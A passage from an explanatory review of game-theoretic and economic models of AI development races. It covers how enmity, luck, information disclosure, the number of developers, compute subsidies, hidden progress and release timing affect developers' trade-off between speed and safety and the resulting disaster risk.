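Luck can also have the opposite effect from the one in the article, making private information safer than public information. With e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk in the 2013 model is 42% under public information and 56% under private information. At m = 8, the risk is about 30% under public information and 25% under private information. In the 2013 model, the danger under private information starts with the weakest developers, which have almost nothing to lose. When luck gives them a real chance of winning, they keep some precautions (nearly half the full level in this example), and stronger developers have less reason to cut theirs.

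These calculations cover only a few combinations of enmity, capability range and luck, and disclosure may still be safer in others. But they remove the support for the general advice in *Information in risky technology races* that developers should reveal their capabilities while progress is uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned readers against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

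### A cube that should be a square

A smaller error concerns races without luck. The August 2023 working paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues states that, as m grows without limit, public information is riskier than private information if

µ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e).

The journal version has the same condition, including the cube. The 2022 draft attributes the condition to Armstrong and colleagues, whose paper gives the risks but not this inequality.

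It is easy to derive the condition from those risks. With two developers and µ at least e + 1, the risk is (e + 1)²/(3µ²) under private information. Under public information, the 2013 formula simplifies to e/µ − e²/(3µ²). Multiplying both by 3µ² shows that public information is riskier when 3eµ − e² is greater than (e + 1)², or

µ > ((e + 1)² + e²)/(3e).

The cube should therefore be a square. With e = 0.5, for example, the correct threshold is 1.67 and the printed one is 2.42. At µ = 2, between the two thresholds, the risk is already higher under public information (22.9%) than under private information (18.8%).

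The corrected condition gives the exact point of change only for enmity e up to about 0.62. For greater enmity, the change happens where µ is below e + 1, and a different formula for private information applies there. With e = 0.9, the change happens near µ = 1.44, the value in the article's figure. Without luck, both risks are about 49.5% at that point.

### When the loser's precautions also count

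To let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the winner's safety level with a weighted average,

γ × (winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (loser's safety),

where γ lies between 0.5 and 1. If γ = 1, only the winner matters, as before. If γ = 0.5, the two developers' precautions count equally, as they might if both carry out dangerous tests during the race.

The effect is easiest to see when nobody knows any capability. Consider what a developer gains from a little more safety. If it wins, which happens half the time, the chance of avoiding disaster rises in proportion to γ, and the developer values success at 1. If it loses, the chance rises in proportion to 1 − γ, but the developer values its rival's success at only 1 − e. The benefit of safety is therefore

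γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e)

times what it was when only the winner's precautions counted. The cost, a lower chance of winning, has not changed, so the equilibrium safety level is multiplied by the same factor.

With e = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the formula gives 55% of its former safety level, before the cap of 1 is applied. At µ = 1.44 and m = 4, the formula originally gave 1.05, so both developers took full precautions. It now gives 0.58, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 42%.

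This is a public-good problem. A public good benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, so each person has a reason to contribute too little. A developer that takes precautions bears the whole loss of speed itself, but part of the benefit comes when its rival wins, and a developer with high enmity cares little about that part. If e were zero, the factor would be 1 for any γ, because each developer would value a safe win by its rival as much as its own.

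Under private or public information, the loser usually has a lower safety level, which raises the risk further. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when enmity is below its maximum, weak developers become more careful, because their precautions now matter even if they lose. In the simulations, this effect is too small to prevent the overall risk from rising.

In their summary for general readers, Emery-Xu and colleagues infer that policymakers should pay more attention to highly capable developers in such races, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. The 2022 draft concludes instead that regulation may need to cover every country in the race because laggards are more willing to cut corners. The recommendations are compatible, since the leader has lost some of its reason to be careful and the laggard had less reason than the leader to begin with.

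A weighted average may still understate the danger from a careless loser. Suppose the winner's safety level is 0.8 and the loser's is 0.2. With equal weights, the average is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. But if each developer switched on a system that could independently cause a disaster, both systems would have to work safely to avoid one. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the risk would be 84%.

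Emery-Xu and colleagues also let developers differ in how much they fear a disaster. A developer that fears it more still cuts its precautions when it faces a less fearful rival, because it expects that rival to cut corners. They apply this to democracies racing against autocracies, assuming that democracies fear disasters more. The research they cite for this assumption is about military casualties, not technology races.

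### Two developers, one choice and no bluffing

The model has only two developers, so it cannot show how luck changes the effect of newcomers or mergers. If luck matters, even a newcomer that is far behind might win, so the leader cannot ignore it as it could in the 2013 model. Several weak developers together could then be a serious threat.

As in the 2013 model, each developer chooses its precautions only once. Decisiveness is also fixed, and both developers know its value. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness rises as a technology matures, which would give developers a reason to be careful early in a race and hasty near the end. They add that a developer that believes the race is uncertain might still cut its precautions if it thinks its rival disagrees.

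Finally, the modeller decides what the developers know, and that information is always accurate. Real developers can choose what to reveal. One that is far ahead may publish its results to discourage its rivals, while one that is barely ahead may prefer to hide them, so rivals could learn something from its silence. A developer that is behind can also bluff, as the Soviet Union did about its missiles in the 1950s. A rule requiring developers to disclose their capabilities would recreate the model's public information only if rivals could check the claims.

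## Market models: how the number of developers affects speed and safety

The models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues leave out money, chips and staff. In Armstrong's 2013 model, a newcomer adds only another random draw of capability. A real newcomer either brings in new resources or takes them from existing developers. Economists who treat AI development as a market get different results for these two cases.

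### One budget, more developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model developers who each divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to *Racing to Ruin*, this model adds market structure to the 2013 one-shot race model. If more developers share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner, and the conditional risk, meaning the chance of disaster once someone reaches AGI, is higher.

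When there are more than a critical number of developers, they still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a disaster would harm a developer whether or not it took part, so developers "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

If every developer gets more resources, AGI arrives sooner, however many developers there are. The conditional risk falls when the number of developers is below the critical number, because they can put more into both safety and speed, but rises when it is above.

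A hypothetical race shows one way this reversal can happen. The winner gains 100, and every developer loses 100 in a disaster, as in the game with careful and hasty developers. Each developer chooses what share of its budget to spend on speed, and that share equals the chance that its system causes a disaster if it wins. A developer's chance of finishing at any moment is proportional to its spending on speed. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would arrive at a rate of 0.6 per year. Developers discount the future at 10% a year.

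| Developers sharing the budget | Disaster risk | Each developer's average payoff when AGI arrives | Disaster risk if every budget is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | +16 | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | −15 | 29% |

With six developers, each expects to lose 15 when AGI arrives. A developer that spent nothing on speed would expect to lose about 27, because it would face nearly the same danger with no chance of winning the prize.

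The results in the last column depend on timing. A developer that spends more on speed is more likely to win, but its system is more dangerous if it does. Its spending also makes AGI arrive sooner for everyone. That is a reason for two developers to hurry, because AGI is good for them on average, but a reason for six to hold back, because it is bad for them on average. Both reasons are weaker when budgets are ten times larger, because AGI will then arrive soon whatever one developer does.

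The critical number in this race is three because the loss from a disaster equals the value of the prize. If the loss were only 50, the critical number would be four. The reversal occurs exactly at the critical number because risk depends on the share of the budget spent on speed. If risk depended on the absolute amount spent on safety, larger budgets would buy more protection, and more developers would have to join before extra resources became harmful.

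Dziuda recommends limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. She and her co-authors also see benefits in a government project that puts safety before speed. Limits on computing power could backfire if there are few developers. To apply this advice, a government would need to know whether the industry has more or fewer developers than the critical number. In the hypothetical race, that number depends on how bad developers think a disaster would be.

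### The price of one more month

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantified the incentive to hurry in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a working paper dated November 2026. In the model, developers race during a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Safety research gets 5%, and customers use the rest.

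The model represents danger as a hazard, the monthly rate of disaster given that none has occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of disaster. More capable systems are more dangerous, but safety knowledge reduces the danger. In the main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage by almost two thirds. A developer that slows down reaches each stage with more knowledge but spends more months there. In this scenario, the extra knowledge lowers the risk more than the extra months raise it, so delay reduces the total risk.

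Suppose N developers each account for an equal share of the industry's hazard, and let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if they all wait one more month. If only one developer waits, cumulative hazard falls by V/N. This protects all N developers, but the one that waits counts only the benefit to itself.

Waiting has two costs for that developer. It receives its payoff a month later, which costs it the monthly discount rate, r. It is also less likely to win the commercial prize. As in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a logistic function gives the chance of winning, and decisiveness, m, measures how much a head start helps. (Gan calls this contest sensitivity and writes κ.) If the prize makes up a share π of everything the developers together stand to gain, this second cost is m(N − 1)π/N. Waiting is worthwhile if

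V/N > r + m(N − 1)π/N,

or, after multiplying by N,

V > Nr + m(N − 1)π.

A common rule that slowed every developer equally would reduce the hazard from all N developers together, without changing anyone's chance of winning. The best rule for the developers as a group would therefore add another month of delay whenever V > r.

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25% a month, m at 0.075 per month and π at one half. With these values, a racing developer waits a month only if doing so reduces cumulative hazard by more than 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25%.

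### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In the main scenario, V rises with the share of computing power spent on research, so a developer that demands a higher V before it will wait ends up going faster. Gan's results for three developers are:

| Case | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
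| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so it grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months. At that point, a developer with a research share of 0.06% still uses more than three times as much computing power for research as a racing developer did at the start.

Gan took the model's inputs of 18 months, a 75% risk and the number of developers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose m so that racing developers would use 50% of their computing power for research. The model is therefore not evidence that a real race would take 18 months or carry a 75% risk. It calculates how much a common rule would slow development if that scenario were right, and the 69-month figure depends on further assumptions about how quickly safety research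 produces results. Gan, the only author, calls the numbers illustrative, not estimates. He says he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and that he checked its output himself.

Halving decisiveness (m) lowers the racing risk from 75% to 49% and lengthens takeoff to 29 months. Doubling it raises the risk to 81%.

### How much of the danger comes from the prize

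Under racing, unlike under the common rule, developers compete for a prize and each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Awarding the prize by lottery cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. This does not necessarily mean that competition for the prize causes nine tenths of the danger.

Removing the prize competition closes much less of the gap when it comes second. If developers first start to count the danger to others but still compete for the prize, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the competition then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The average share closed by removing the competition, over the two orders, is 65%.

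The order in which the two causes are removed matters because their effects multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the harm it does will accept three times as much danger for any private gain, including a better chance of winning the prize. Removing either cause therefore eliminates most of the racing, so whichever is removed first appears to account for most of it.

The result also depends on the risk of a full-speed takeoff. If that risk is 25% instead of 75%, removing the prize competition closes 69% of the gap when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, for an average of 44%. The calibration fails if the risk is below about 12%, because impatience and disregard for others are already enough to push developers past 50% research. It also fails if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. The claim that both causes make developers race faster than they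 would under a common rule is much better supported than any particular estimate of how much each cause contributes.

### A fourth developer

In the main version of the model, each new developer makes the others race harder. A developer waits another month only if V exceeds 5.0% with two developers, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. The share of computing power used for research rises from 11% with two developers to 50% with three and 95% with four, and the risk of disaster rises from 53% to 75% to 81%.

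The 95% is all that remains after developers put 5% into safety, so it leaves nothing for customers. Developers in the model accept this because their payoffs exclude revenue from customers during takeoff. Real developers need that revenue to pay for their chips, so the model probably exaggerates how hard four developers would race.

Gan holds each developer's computing power constant in this comparison, so a newcomer adds to the industry's total. He also holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given research share, which makes each developer's system less dangerous when another joins. This is physically odd, but it isolates the effect on incentives.

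Gan then assumes, more naturally, that each developer's system is as dangerous as before. The threshold for V is then 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the developers stand to gain as their number grows. Developers therefore choose the same research share whether there are two or five, but the cumulative hazard is two and a half times as high with five. He finds that total risk rises with each developer added, from one up to five, but does not prove that it always would.

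### One developer slows down

If one of the three racing developers adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06% alone, the other two cut their shares only from 50% to 35%. The disaster risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if all three followed the rule.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about unilateral promises. In their model, if one developer can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave everyone better off. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When one developer falls back, each rival's chance of winning rises, so it has more to lose in a disaster, which favours caution. But a month's head start also adds more to a rival's chance of winning as that chance gets closer to one half, which favours speed. If the prize is large compared with what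 developers keep if they lose, the first effect is stronger and rivals slow down too. If the prize is small, rivals speed up in response to slight restraint. With Gan's numbers, the two effects cancel, so rivals respond only to greater restraint.

### If every finding were published at once

Gan's most surprising result is about open source. In its ideal form, every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings, so they all share a single frontier. Extra research by one developer then advances all of them equally, so nobody can get ahead and speed no longer affects who wins the prize.

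Publication also makes developers take account of all the danger. One developer's research brings everyone's arrival forward by 1/N as much as if all N developers did the same, and it raises the shared hazard by the same fraction. The developer therefore compares the full V with r, as the common rule does, and average research falls to the same 0.06%. With separate frontiers and a lottery for the prize, average research would fall only to 0.33%.

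In the 2013 model, helping laggards catch up is dangerous because close rivals can still overtake one another, which is impossible under Gan's ideal. Partial publication could bring rivals close together while leaving them able to overtake one another, which may be worse than either secrecy or full openness.

Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of the ideal in three ways. First, they are usually late. If developers published after three months, one of them could hold a three-month lead, and with m at 0.075 its chance of winning would rise from 33% to 39%. Second, developers keep some research private, which can let them get ahead again. Third, foreign rivals can read what domestic developers publish without publishing anything themselves. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of the model, but they would restore the competition for the prize and enter it with everyone else's findings.

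The result also assumes that developers with the same findings have the same chance of winning the prize. A developer with more chips or more customers might turn shared findings into better products sooner, so it could still gain by speeding up research.

### The White House Accord in the model

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord does not limit the pace of development, so in the model each developer would gain as much from speed as before and would continue to race.

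Audits might still lead developers to do more safety research. If all three raised it from 5% to 25% of their computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if they did not also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. They are less willing to wait because safety research has already removed part of the hazard, so delay would reduce the risk by less. With the same share of computing power devoted to safety, a common rule on research would reduce the risk to 4%.

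A fall of 21 percentage points is still substantial. But Gan assumes the increase to 25%, which the accord does not require, and the model cannot show how well the accord's audits would work. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company would postpone a release because of an auditor's findings. If companies regularly did this, the accord would affect speed after all, although it sets no penalty for companies that refuse to postpone.

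### Cheaper computing power and subsidies

Governments and chip suppliers can also change what resources cost. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning but can also make its system harder to keep safe. The parameter θ measures how much harder.

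For two identical developers, a higher price for computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ > α/β, where α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with the computing power spent on each. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c raised to the power α − θβ. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2. Doubling both kinds of spending then raises performance by 41% but lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by 29%, so cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by 19%.

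A large enough subsidy to only one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wishes. The rivals can then barely compete, so the favoured developer can turn its attention to safety, like a leader far ahead in the 2013 model. A smaller subsidy may do harm. When performance makes safety much harder, subsidizing the more productive developer is better than subsidizing its rival, because a wider gap reduces the pressure on the likely winner. But if θ is very high, giving no subsidy may be best.

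Supporting the more safety-conscious developer is only sometimes the safer choice. It is safer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the other developer greatly underestimates how hard safety is. But if the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, subsidizing the less fearful one is often safer. That developer cuts safety in response to competition, so giving it a lead improves safety more, while the more fearful one stays fairly careful even when it is behind.

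Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the game on a computer for many combinations of parameter values. They describe the patterns as robust observations, not mathematically proven results.

### What stays the same when a developer joins

The effect of having more developers depends on what else changes with their number. The table compares cases with more developers to two cases in which the number stays the same and resources grow.

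| Model | What increases | What stays the same | Speed | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Developers | Total resources | Rises | Rises |
| Gan, main version | Developers | Computing power per developer; total hazard at a given research share | Rises until developers reach the limit | Rises until developers reach the limit |
| Gan, alternative | Developers | Computing power per developer; hazard per developer at a given research share | Each developer may slow down once there are more than three | Rises in the cases calculated, up to five |
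| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Resources per developer | Number of developers | Rises | Falls below the critical number, rises above it |
| Jensen and colleagues | Computing power, through a lower price | Number of developers | No arrival date in the model | Rises if θ > α/β, falls if θ < α/β |

A newcomer that hires staff and buys scarce chips away from existing developers comes close to the first row. One whose investors pay for new chip factories and data centres adds to the total, as in the second and third rows. Which of those two rows applies depends on where the danger comes from. The third fits better if every developer's experiments could cause a disaster, because each newcomer then adds a source of danger.

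The same distinction applies when the number of developers falls. A merger that keeps all the staff and chips is the reverse of the first row, so it should reduce both speed and risk. If a developer closes and its chips go unused, total resources also shrink. If the remaining developers buy the chips, each has more resources. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, this lowers risk only while the number of developers is below the critical number.

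Adding developers increases the risk in all of these market models. It does so in the 2013 model too, except when developers know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. The models' results differ much more on resources, so limiting or subsidizing computing power could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how many developers there are and how much harder safety becomes as systems improve.

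## Models played over time: leaders, laggards and hidden progress

Real developers can watch a rival, catch up with it, hold back a finished system for more tests, or pause and start again. One-shot models omit these options, but models played over time include some of them and reach different conclusions about capability gaps as a result. A laggard that might catch up has a reason to wait, and a leader that slows down has to consider how its rival will respond.

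### A laggard that can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that each want to be first to deploy a powerful technology. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in every period it has a fixed chance of rising by one level. After seeing each other's level, the states decide whether to deploy or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, from level 2 on, a weaker one that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race, but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can win without risk.

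Enmity (e) has the same meaning as in the 2013 model. A disaster costs each state 1, and a rival's victory costs e.

Take the numbers behind one of Stafford and colleagues' charts, with the leader at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. If the laggard deploys its technology, it causes a disaster 11% of the time and wins 3% of the time. Otherwise nothing happens and the race goes on. The leader can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% chance of disaster and a 13% chance of winning, because it knows more. Each state has a 1% chance per period of reaching the next level. Solving the game gives these results:

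| Enmity | Laggard | Leader | Disaster risk with a gap | Disaster risk once the laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Waits | Waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | Waits | Waits | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | Waits | Deploys the weaker version | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | Deploys | Deploys the weaker version | 41% | 6.8% |

The first threshold comes from comparing waiting with deploying the weaker version once. If two states at level 2 both wait, each has an even chance of winning safely, so each expects to lose e/2. Deploying once ends the race 14% of the time and so avoids that expected loss, but has a 1% chance of causing disaster. It is worthwhile if 0.14 × e/2 is more than 0.01, or e is above about 0.14.

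When enmity is 0.9, losing is almost as bad as a disaster, and a laggard that waits will probably lose. It therefore gambles on a technology that is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win it the race. If the laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%, so the shared risk falls.

Stafford and colleagues conclude that a gap is safer than a tie if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, and more dangerous if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable. A laggard whose technology is too weak to win waits no matter how much it dreads losing. In this example, catching up lowers the risk by 34 percentage points when enmity is 0.9 but raises it by only 0.1 points when enmity is 0.5.

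A reckless laggard can also make the leader less careful. Once the leader wins, the laggard can no longer cause a disaster, so the leader has a reason to deploy early even if it would otherwise prefer to wait.

The authors do not recommend that other countries routinely help laggards. They think reducing enmity may be better, and in their calculations it never raises the lowest achievable risk. They also point out that more openness between rivals could make two hostile states more cautious by bringing them level, but could also make a laggard strong enough to gamble when it was previously too weak.

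### Safer technology, used more often

In the same model, research that makes the most powerful version of a technology safer can increase the risk of disaster through risk compensation, because states then use that version when they would otherwise have used a weaker one or waited.

In an example with enmity of 0.3, the weaker version of the technology always carries a 5% risk. If the most powerful version carries a 25% risk, the leader and the laggard both wait, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. The overall risk of disaster is then about 4%. If safety research cuts the risk of the most powerful version to 15%, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall risk rises to about 16%. Even if research made the most powerful version as safe as the weaker one, the overall risk would be about 5%, still higher than before the research.

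The effect depends on the states having been cautious to begin with. When enmity is high, they may already be deploying their most powerful technology, and then safety research makes it less dangerous. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a weaker version of the technology safe so that states choose it instead. Waiting is a problem in the example because the research never reduces the danger enough.

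### Racing and pacing

States in that model make progress by luck and decide only when to deploy. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and adds to its capability. Pausing does not reduce capability.

Safety advances at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Safety might stand for alignment research or for how well institutions are prepared. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the safety threshold. Once the leader is above it, both firms face a hazard that stays the same or grows as the leader moves further above the threshold. A leader that pauses above the threshold is still in danger until safety catches up.

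A firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at a rate of exp(αA − βB). Here α measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β how much its rival's capability lowers it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. The firms care about a disaster only because it would permanently end their profits.

Two strategies are central to the analysis. A firm that follows the *racing* strategy always develops at full speed. The *pacing* strategy depends on the firm's position:

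- A laggard races until it catches up.
- A leader may race for a while, but then pauses above the threshold, or keeps to safety's speed on it, while its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, it races on.
- Firms that are level race up to the safety threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up, unless they are so far above it that racing on pays better.

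Suppose that two firms are level at the safety threshold, with g = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, so α − β = 0.1. For simplicity, assume the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. If both firms pace, their capabilities grow at half speed and their profits grow by 5% per unit of time, without risk. If both race, their profits grow by 10%, but they face the hazard. The hazard reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would, so joint racing and joint pacing are worth the same when the hazard is 0.05 per unit of time, and joint pacing is worth more when it is higher. In general, the break-even hazard is (1 − g)(α − β).

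Pacing is an equilibrium once the hazard is at least 0.05, provided that each firm responds at once to its rival's racing by racing too. Neither firm can get ahead unseen, so a firm that starts racing ends up with the payoff from joint racing, which at that hazard is no better than the payoff from pacing. Without this response, comparing the two payoffs would not show that pacing is an equilibrium. In the invented prisoner's dilemma, mutual care also had the higher payoff but was not an equilibrium.

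Joint racing can also remain an equilibrium. If the rival will race whatever happens, a leader at the safety threshold gives up 0.5 units of capability for each unit of time it paces instead of racing. This reduces its profit by 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%, but it avoids the hazard for that time. Pacing is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above 0.15, or (1 − g)α in general. This threshold is higher than the first because a rival that also slowed down would restore 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the leader's profit.

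When the hazard is below 0.05, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is impossible. Between 0.05 and 0.15, both strategies are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. Above 0.15, only pacing is an equilibrium. If the hazard grows with distance, the same two thresholds apply to an average that Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the growing hazard.

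In an example from the middle region, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. The leader starts at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10. If both use the pacing strategy, the leader advances in step with safety, the rival catches up, and neither ever faces danger. If the rival uses the racing strategy, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by pacing until the rival catches up and then racing, but 0.3448 by racing immediately. The leader prefers to race because pacing would give up its lead for only a short period of safety.

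Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the constant-hazard example, the thresholds fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.15 to 0.06. If the hazard grows with distance, patience also helps sustain pacing, since the worst dangers of a race come later. But even under the pacing strategy, firms that start far above the safety threshold keep racing, because safety would take too long to catch up and they would be in danger while they waited.

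### Progress hidden until deployment

The argument for pacing relies on each firm seeing immediately when the other speeds up. Firms can often see only the systems their rivals have deployed, while the rivals use more capable ones internally. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by a lag of L units of time before a new capability becomes visible and starts to bring in profits or create risk.

During the lag, a firm can race while its rival still paces. By the time the rival notices, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but at equal speeds it never closes the gap. A longer lag therefore makes secret racing more rewarding.

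In the constant-hazard example, suppose that the hazard is 0.1 and the firms discount future profits at 20% per unit of time. Pacing is then worth 6.67 times a firm's current rate of profit. The value of secret racing is

10 − 5 exp(−0.1L).

Without a lag, this is 5, the value of joint racing. It reaches 6.67 when L is about 4.1, and with a longer lag the firm would rather race. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

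| Hazard | Equilibria if progress is visible at once | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Racing | None |
| 0.06 | Racing and pacing | 0.7 |
| 0.10 | Racing and pacing | 4.1 |
| 0.14 | Racing and pacing | 13 |
| 0.16 | Pacing | Any |

Hidden progress therefore does the most harm when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing attractive. In this version of the model, racing by both firms remains a Nash equilibrium at every lag, even when the hazard is high, because danger depends on the more capable system. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

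Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In the 2013 model, developers move only once, and knowing each other's capability can make them less careful. But firms that move repeatedly can also use this knowledge to notice when a rival stops pacing.

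Assuming that undeployed systems have no effect probably understates the harm from secrecy. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which a laboratory with better internal models can develop the next model faster. A hidden lead would then grow by itself. Internal systems might also cause accidents before anyone outside the laboratory knows the systems exist.

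### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

Choi and colleagues model two equally capable firms that can each release an AI system now, or test it first and perhaps release it in a second period. Each system is either safe or unsafe, and faults in the two may be related, since firms often build on similar models. A release reveals for certain whether a system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it is not. Only a firm that has released an unsafe system pays for the damage. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when the other joins.

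Suppose that each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and that the two are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe system earns a profit of 1 per period if it has the whole market, an unsafe one costs its owner 1, and testing finds every fault. An early release therefore loses money on average in the first period and reveals nothing that tests would not. If the first firm to release keeps 90% of the market, each firm's expected profits are:

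| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests first | 0.225 | 0.045 |
| Firm releases now | 0.305 | 0.175 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms release now.

If the first firm to release would keep only 65% of the market, there are two equilibria. Each firm is content to test as long as the other does. But if one is going to release now, the other prefers to release too, partly because the two firms would then share any first-period loss. The paper attributes this kind of premature release to the fear of missing out. If the first firm would keep less than about 61%, the advantage of releasing first is too small and both firms test before releasing.

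Related faults make premature release more likely because both systems are more often safe at the same time. The firms then share the market, and an early start is most valuable. In the example with a 90% share, if the faults were unrelated, early release would no longer be the best choice against a rival that tests, and it would be only one of two equilibria.

When tests are less reliable, a firm may instead wait to learn from its rival's release. Suppose that the chance of a fault is 59%, tests find 80% of faults, and the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market. Each firm's expected payoff is 0.115 if both release now and 0.099 if both test. But a firm that waits while its rival releases has an expected payoff of 0.164, because it learns whether its own system is safe without having to test or release it first. Each firm therefore prefers that the other release first, so both wait.

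Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry because the firms would earn more together by releasing. But if an unsafe system does great harm to society, it is usually best if neither firm releases early, so a firm's reluctance to go first protects the public.

As the chance of a fault rises, the main problem changes from firms releasing too early to firms releasing too little. In the main case, where liability equals the profit from a safe system, no firm releases early once the chance is above about 73%. The risk deters firms in this model because a firm that waits avoids the cost of its rival's mistake.

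If a disaster harms everyone, waiting offers no such protection. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two developers close to deploying AGI. Suppose that deployment costs 10 and has an even chance of being safe, that the prize is worth 100, and that a disaster would cost each developer 200. The first to deploy expects 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and the other expects −100. Deploying first is better by 40, and this would not change if a disaster cost 2,000, because both developers bear that cost whichever of them deploys. Tan calls the range of prizes for which developers deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, it runs from 20 to 220, and it widens as the disaster gets worse. The argument assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If neither deployed, both would get zero instead of −60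 and −100. The model therefore describes developers that have already given up on mutual restraint, and it does not show that the size of a disaster can never deter developers.

### Who cuts safety, the leader or the laggard?

When capabilities are known in the 2013 model, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by enmity (Δ/e), so a wider gap never makes the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their laggard can deploy a dangerous system before the leader has won. If enmity is high enough for the laggard to do so, it becomes the main source of danger.

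In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the laggard races under both strategies, but it adds no danger while it is behind, because the hazard depends only on the leader. The leader slows down because the hazard is high and it expects its rival to pace after catching up, even though it loses its lead by waiting. In the 2013 model, by contrast, the leader becomes careful because it has a comfortable lead. If the laggard also slowed down, the leader would have to wait longer and would have less reason to pause.

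Greater rivalry can also make restraint easier to sustain in this model. The model does not include enmity, but it has a similar parameter, β, which is the harm that a rival's capability does to a firm's profits. With α at 0.3 and g at 0.5, the hazard at which firms can sustain pacing falls from 0.10 to 0.05 when β rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A higher β means that each firm suffers more from the other's progress when both race, so both gain more from mutual restraint. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Stafford and colleagues, greater enmity never makes developers more careful, because it makes losing worse and developers have no way to hold back in exchange for a rival doing the same.

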